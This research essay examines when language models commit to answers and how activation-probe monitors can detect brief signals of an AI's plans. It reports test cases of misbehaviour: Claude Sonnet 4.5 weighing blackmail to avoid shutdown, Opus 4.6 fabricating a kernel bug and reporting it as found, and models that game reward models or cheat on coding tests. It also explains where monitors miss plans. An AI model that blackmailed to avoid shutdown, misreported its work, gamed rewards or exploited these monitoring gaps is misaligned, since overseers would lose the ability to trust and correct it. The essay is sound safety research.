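A model can settle on an answer abruptly during its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning, leaving out problems that the model could solve without reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, the sentence that most increased confidence typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next most influential sentence. The model often went through other answers with fairly high confidence before that sentence, and usually kept its final answer afterwards. The switch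 came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

After this point, the answer probably persists in large part because of the text itself. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they kept only the text up to the switch and changed 20% of its numbers, the model gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they kept the whole text and changed 20% of the numbers after the switch, it did so 95% of the time. The later reasoning still has some effect, since changing half of its numbers lowered this rate to 72%.

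Models commit much later on other tasks. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once it gives the correct answer and never switches away from it. On arithmetic problems, at most 18.8% of responses were committed halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44.4% were committed 80% of the way through. A later digit or carry can still change the result, so an early guess is of little use.

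### Does an early commitment become irreversible?

Jacopin makes the stronger claim that early layers determine the answer in small transformers and no later layer corrects it. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that later layers can't change the answer. The claim also concerns persistence across layers while the model produces a single token, not persistence across a long text.

When Llama-3.2-1B answered factual questions, replacing the hidden states at a name such as "Ferrari" in the first four layers changed 22.5% of predictions, while replacing them in the last four changed none. Jacopin concludes that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12. But we would also see this result if the relevant information had already moved from the name to later positions, as happens with the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B.

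In Gemma-2-2B, Jacopin also added a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25. This didn't change the model's output or the behaviour of an attention head in layer 21 that seemed to carry the original choice. The head's behaviour was bound to stay the same, because later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model is processing the same token. The unchanged output is better evidence, but the intervention may have been too late or too weak to alter it.

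In another of Jacopin's experiments, however, Gemma-2-2B rhymed in two of ten couplets with all its layers and in eight when Jacopin skipped the last two. Ten couplets are too few for a firm conclusion, but the last layers seem to have displaced rhymes that the earlier layers would have produced.

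## What do short-lived signals mean for monitoring a model's plans?

A model with 80 layers produces 32,000 hidden states over a 400-token reply. A monitor that reads them has to make a single decision about whether to flag the reply. If a plan is readable in only a few of those states, the decision depends heavily on which layers and positions the monitor reads and how it combines their scores.

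### Choosing layers and positions

The last layers are a poor place to look for a plan, because by then the hidden state mostly represents the next token. Researchers usually read the middle of the network. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers of Llama-3.3-70B on held-out training data and chose layer 31 of 80. But reading a single layer can miss a signal that lasts for only a short stretch of the network, as the intermediate results of Opus 4.5's arithmetic did. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reduced this risk by reading six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

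Line breaks, the ends of prompts and the starts of replies are natural positions to check. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests reading the user's message too. In one example, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", although the user hasn't asked for anything yet. In the base model, the same position shows only words like "pain" and "feels".

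A probe that reads too late, once a statement is complete, may learn to recognize falsehoods instead of an intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) therefore leaves out the last five tokens of each response during training. For example, training might include the hidden states for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false.

### A signal at two tokens out of 400

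Suppose a plan is readable at only two tokens of a 400-token reply. Averaging the scores of all the tokens dilutes the signal 200-fold. Checking a random tenth of the tokens, perhaps to save money, would include at least one of the two only 19% of the time:

$$1-\frac{360}{400}\cdot\frac{359}{399}\approx 0.19$$

The monitor could instead flag a reply if any token scores above a threshold. This avoids the dilution but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each innocent token does so 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the monitor flags a third of innocent replies:

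$$1-0.999^{400}\approx 0.33$$

In practice, neighbouring tokens often have similar scores, so false alarms would cluster. If they came in runs of ten, only about 4% of innocent replies would contain any. If the scores were independent, limiting false alarms to 1% of innocent replies would require a false-alarm rate of one token in 40,000. That would mean a higher threshold, and the monitor might then miss the plan.

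That depends on how strong the signal is. The table shows how often each method would catch two hypothetical plans. It assumes that the scores of innocent tokens are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each method's threshold is set to flag 1% of innocent replies.

| Effect of the plan on the scores | Average over all tokens | Highest single token |
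|---|---|---|
| **Adds 5 at two tokens** | 3% | 97% |
| **Adds 0.5 at every token** | Almost 100% | 7% |

Averaging works well for the second plan because it cancels noise. The average of 400 independent scores varies only a twentieth as much as a single score, so a weak signal stands out if it's present throughout. The best method therefore depends on how long the signal lasts, which a monitor's designer often won't know. One compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average.

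### How the methods do on real text

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining token scores. Their probes detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could contribute to serious harm. The best methods were a plain average and two kinds of weighted average. One of these, the attention probe, learns which tokens to give more weight:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}\,(v\cdot h_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}}$$

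Here $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$. The learned vector $v$ measures how strongly that state suggests high stakes, and $q$ determines how much weight the state gets. Reading only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the highest score did fairly well on medical data, where a few specific words may reveal the stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that averaging works because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. This makes their task more like the second row of the table than the first, so their ranking of methods may not hold for a plan whose signal is brief.

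A test at Google DeepMind is closer to the two-token problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read the user's prompt rather than the model's plans, but some test prompts contain a single harmful request among up to a million tokens of code. The researchers trained the probes in this table only on shorter prompts.

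| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain average** | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| **Attention weights over the whole prompt** | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| **Attention weights within ten-token windows, then the highest window** | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| **Highest score from each of 20 heads, added together** | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The plain average missed only 13.7% of short attacks, so dilution probably explains most of its failure on long ones. The method in the last row has the opposite problem, because the researchers set its threshold on short prompts and a longer prompt has many more chances to produce a high score.

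Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe did nearly as well without that expense. We expect it to detect brief plans too, but Kramár and colleagues didn't test this.

The best way to combine information across tokens also depends on how researchers train the probe. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies how to detect made-up answers. Taking the maximum across tokens did worse than averaging in nine of twelve settings when applied to raw hidden states. It did better in all twelve when a small network first transformed each token's hidden state.

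*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum lowered accuracy in all six cases tested. The probes' directions came from the last token alone, so they may not have suited the other tokens. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), learned attention weights did worse than a plain average, especially on long replies. Because these results are mixed, developers need to test a monitor on text of the length and kind it will be used on.

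### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A probe with a high AUC can still miss many positive cases when false alarms have to be rare. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUC above 0.91, but the best one caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best language model that read the text caught 55%.

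The gap is larger in *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests probes on AI agents that falsify information. The AUC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Gemini produced the transcripts, while the hidden states came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed them. The probe therefore measured how one model represents another's deception, which is different from finding a plan in the deceiving model.

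A mediocre probe can still be useful as a first filter because it takes so little computation to run. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less than comparable language-model monitors. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the cases where their probe's score was inconclusive. The combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

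This arrangement works better for detecting harmful requests than for detecting hidden plans, because a language model can confirm that a request is harmful by reading it but can't confirm a plan that exists only in hidden states. The second stage would need another way to read those states, or would have to wait until the monitored model acts.

### Asking a question to bring information back

A monitor can recover information that has faded from the current position by adding a question that prompts the model to retrieve it. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this after each tool call an agent makes, with questions such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the hidden states once with the answer "No." supplied and once with "Yes.", then use the difference between the two scores. Anything in the context that raises both scores equally cancels out.

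The probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the text. The main test uses simulated agents, some of which were told to carry out a hidden side task. The strongest probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on one set of environments and 0.980 on another. The best language models that read only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

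However, this mainly tests whether a probe catches sabotage once it has started. A step counts as positive only once the agent begins the side task. Earlier steps count as negative, even though the agent already has its instructions, so recognizing the intention in advance would lower a probe's accuracy. In the example that Hollinsworth and colleagues show, the score crosses the threshold just as the side task begins.

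*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) examines hidden states from before an agent decides whether to deceive. These states contain information that predicts the agent's later behaviour. But the labels record only what the agent did, so the study treats the signal as a predictor of behaviour, not as direct evidence of intent.

### What the J-lens showed in Anthropic's audits

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine several transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant at a company. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The table shows some of the words in the readout before the model wrote anything.

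| Point in the prompt | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| **Emails about the affair** | leverage, black(mail), compromise, scandal |
| **End of the incriminating email** | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| **Announcement of the shutdown** | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation |
| **Time showing that the shutdown is near** | destruction, death, shutdown |
| **Last position before the reply** | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

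Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, even though these signals look like a plan taking shape. Words such as "leverage" and "threatening" also describe the situation itself, and a model could well represent them while deciding against blackmail. A monitor that flagged them would often raise an alarm about a model that went on to behave well.

The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognized the scenario as artificial. To see whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 such words and word fragments from the middle layers at every position. The model then called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

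So test awareness was only part of what had prevented blackmail. Even with the directions removed, the model declined in 93% of runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. Gurnee and colleagues compared these runs with unaltered ones, not with runs in which they removed unrelated words, so general disruption may explain some of the increase. Their published examples do fit their explanation, because the altered model treats the shutdown as real. For a developer, a test with no bad behaviour is therefore less reassuring when the hidden states show that the model recognized the test.

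In another transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 looks for a bug in an operating system kernel, fails to find one, and decides to insert a bug and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appears in the readout at the comma where the model changes course. "Fake" appears at the verb "add", before the model has written anything that suggests deception, and stays there while the model wavers between fabricating a bug and making another honest attempt. A monitor that skipped the comma would miss "panic" but could still catch "fake".

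The word "fake" means different things in different transcripts. In the blackmail scenario it refers to the test, and in the bug hunt it refers to the model's own fabrication. In a third transcript, Opus 4.5 reads search results that an auditor invented, and "fake", "injection" and "fraud" appear because the model has correctly recognized the results as an attack. An alarm triggered by single words would not distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that has noticed a deception.

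### From selected transcripts to routine detection

These cases show that relevant information can be readable at or before the moment of a decision, but they don't provide a detection rate. The researchers chose transcripts that were already of interest, picked out informative positions, and didn't report how often "panic" appears at a comma in an honest coding session.

They tested one signal more systematically. Their score for test awareness compares the J-lens probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. They checked it against natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states in words and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. The score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, it would raise about 940 false alarms in this collection, nearly five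 times the 198 positions it was meant to find.

Scores for evaluations and ordinary use also overlap. Of 16 sets of evaluations, 12 scored higher on average than real coding sessions, and only 10 scored higher than real conversations. Gurnee and colleagues present this two-word score as a proof of concept and expect a longer word list, with a language model to filter the results, to do better.

In another experiment, an automated investigator received six transcripts and 18 claims about what the audited model had represented internally. The investigator chose which positions to read. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well with the J-lens as with natural language autoencoders. In one of the other two, a model that had seen a reward function that rewards even numbers was asked for a random odd number and answered 42. The J-lens showed "reward" but not enough to establish how the model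 represented what it was doing. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens on this transcript, compared with 10 with the autoencoders.

The correct answers came from an earlier study that used the same autoencoders, which favours the autoencoders. More importantly, the investigator knew which claims to check, whereas a routine monitor would have to detect a plan that nobody had described beforehand.

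### Alarms about plans that come to nothing

A model can encode a plan and never use it. Ma and Rui's probes could decode the rhyme at the newline in several models whose output barely depended on that position. Later layers can also override a plan, as in the chess puzzles that Leela solves in an earlier layer but gets wrong in its final output. In either case, a monitor could read the hidden state correctly and still mispredict what the model will do.

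In another example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it had earlier rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout immediately afterwards, as if the model were about to object, but it went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a feature associated with deception might help produce the deception or be a byproduct of it. A byproduct would still make a good alarm if it reliably accompanied deception. But suppressing it wouldn't stop the deception, and it would be harder to know whether it would still accompany deception in a new situation.

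A probe may also recognize only the situations in which models tend to misbehave. Hanna and Ameisen raise a similar objection to studies that treat a readable future output as a plan. If those situations can be recognized from the prompt, a monitor that reads the prompt could work just as well as the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have a strong control for this. They used two models that deny having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so you can't tell from the text which model is lying. Their probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The hidden states evidently contain information about the model's goal that the text doesn't. But the conversation is about that goal, which probably makes it easier to detect than a plan that nobody has mentioned.

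### Plans that the monitor misses

A monitor can miss a plan by reading the wrong token position. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were active at the newline but not in the middle of the line. In models that retrieve the rhyme late, a monitor may be able to read it only a few tokens before the model writes it. If a model produces 50 tokens per second, a plan that appears ten tokens ahead gives a fifth of a second's warning. An automatic monitor could pause the output in that time, but a person couldn't review the plan.

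A plan may also depend on computations that a particular readout doesn't show. To test how much a model relies on the representations visible through the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could answer almost no two-step questions. But it did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. A model can therefore do many tasks well without these representations.

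The lens can miss well-practised behaviour, and it may also respond weakly to some representations. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* finds that the lens's response changes predictably when researchers alter a task to make the effects of the features involved more coherent or less coherent. The lack of a strong readout is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no plan.

Removing the J-lens directions harmed the model's answers to maths problems less when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing lets the model record intermediate results in the text instead of holding them internally. A monitor that reads the text could then catch those written results even if an internal readout misses them.

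### What lasting goals make easier

When a goal stays represented, choosing where to monitor is much less of a problem. In the model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens words at the start of replies to all kinds of prompts, even "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared there in a comparison model without the goal. A developer can look for such a goal by comparing the two models' J-lens words at a fixed position in a few replies.

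But even a lasting signal may depend on the context. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" at the start of the model's replies. These words were most common when the researchers made the reply begin with "I", and less common on average over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself. The lens didn't show this signal on requests that didn't involve code, so an audit limited to ordinary conversation would have missed it.

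A constant signal can't reveal when a model will act. In the first model, "reward" and "bias" were only somewhat more common on prompts that gave it a chance to act, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, to which it tends to add chocolate. An alarm triggered by either word would go off in nearly every conversation. In the coding model, the deceptive words that seemed to predict cheating had appeared after it trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat.

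To predict a particular act, a monitor needs a signal that changes shortly beforehand, such as a representation of the opportunity or of the next step. These signals are more likely to be brief than signs of a standing goal, so the monitor would have to read many positions and would raise more false alarms. Evidence of a standing goal could help developers decide which models warrant such monitoring.
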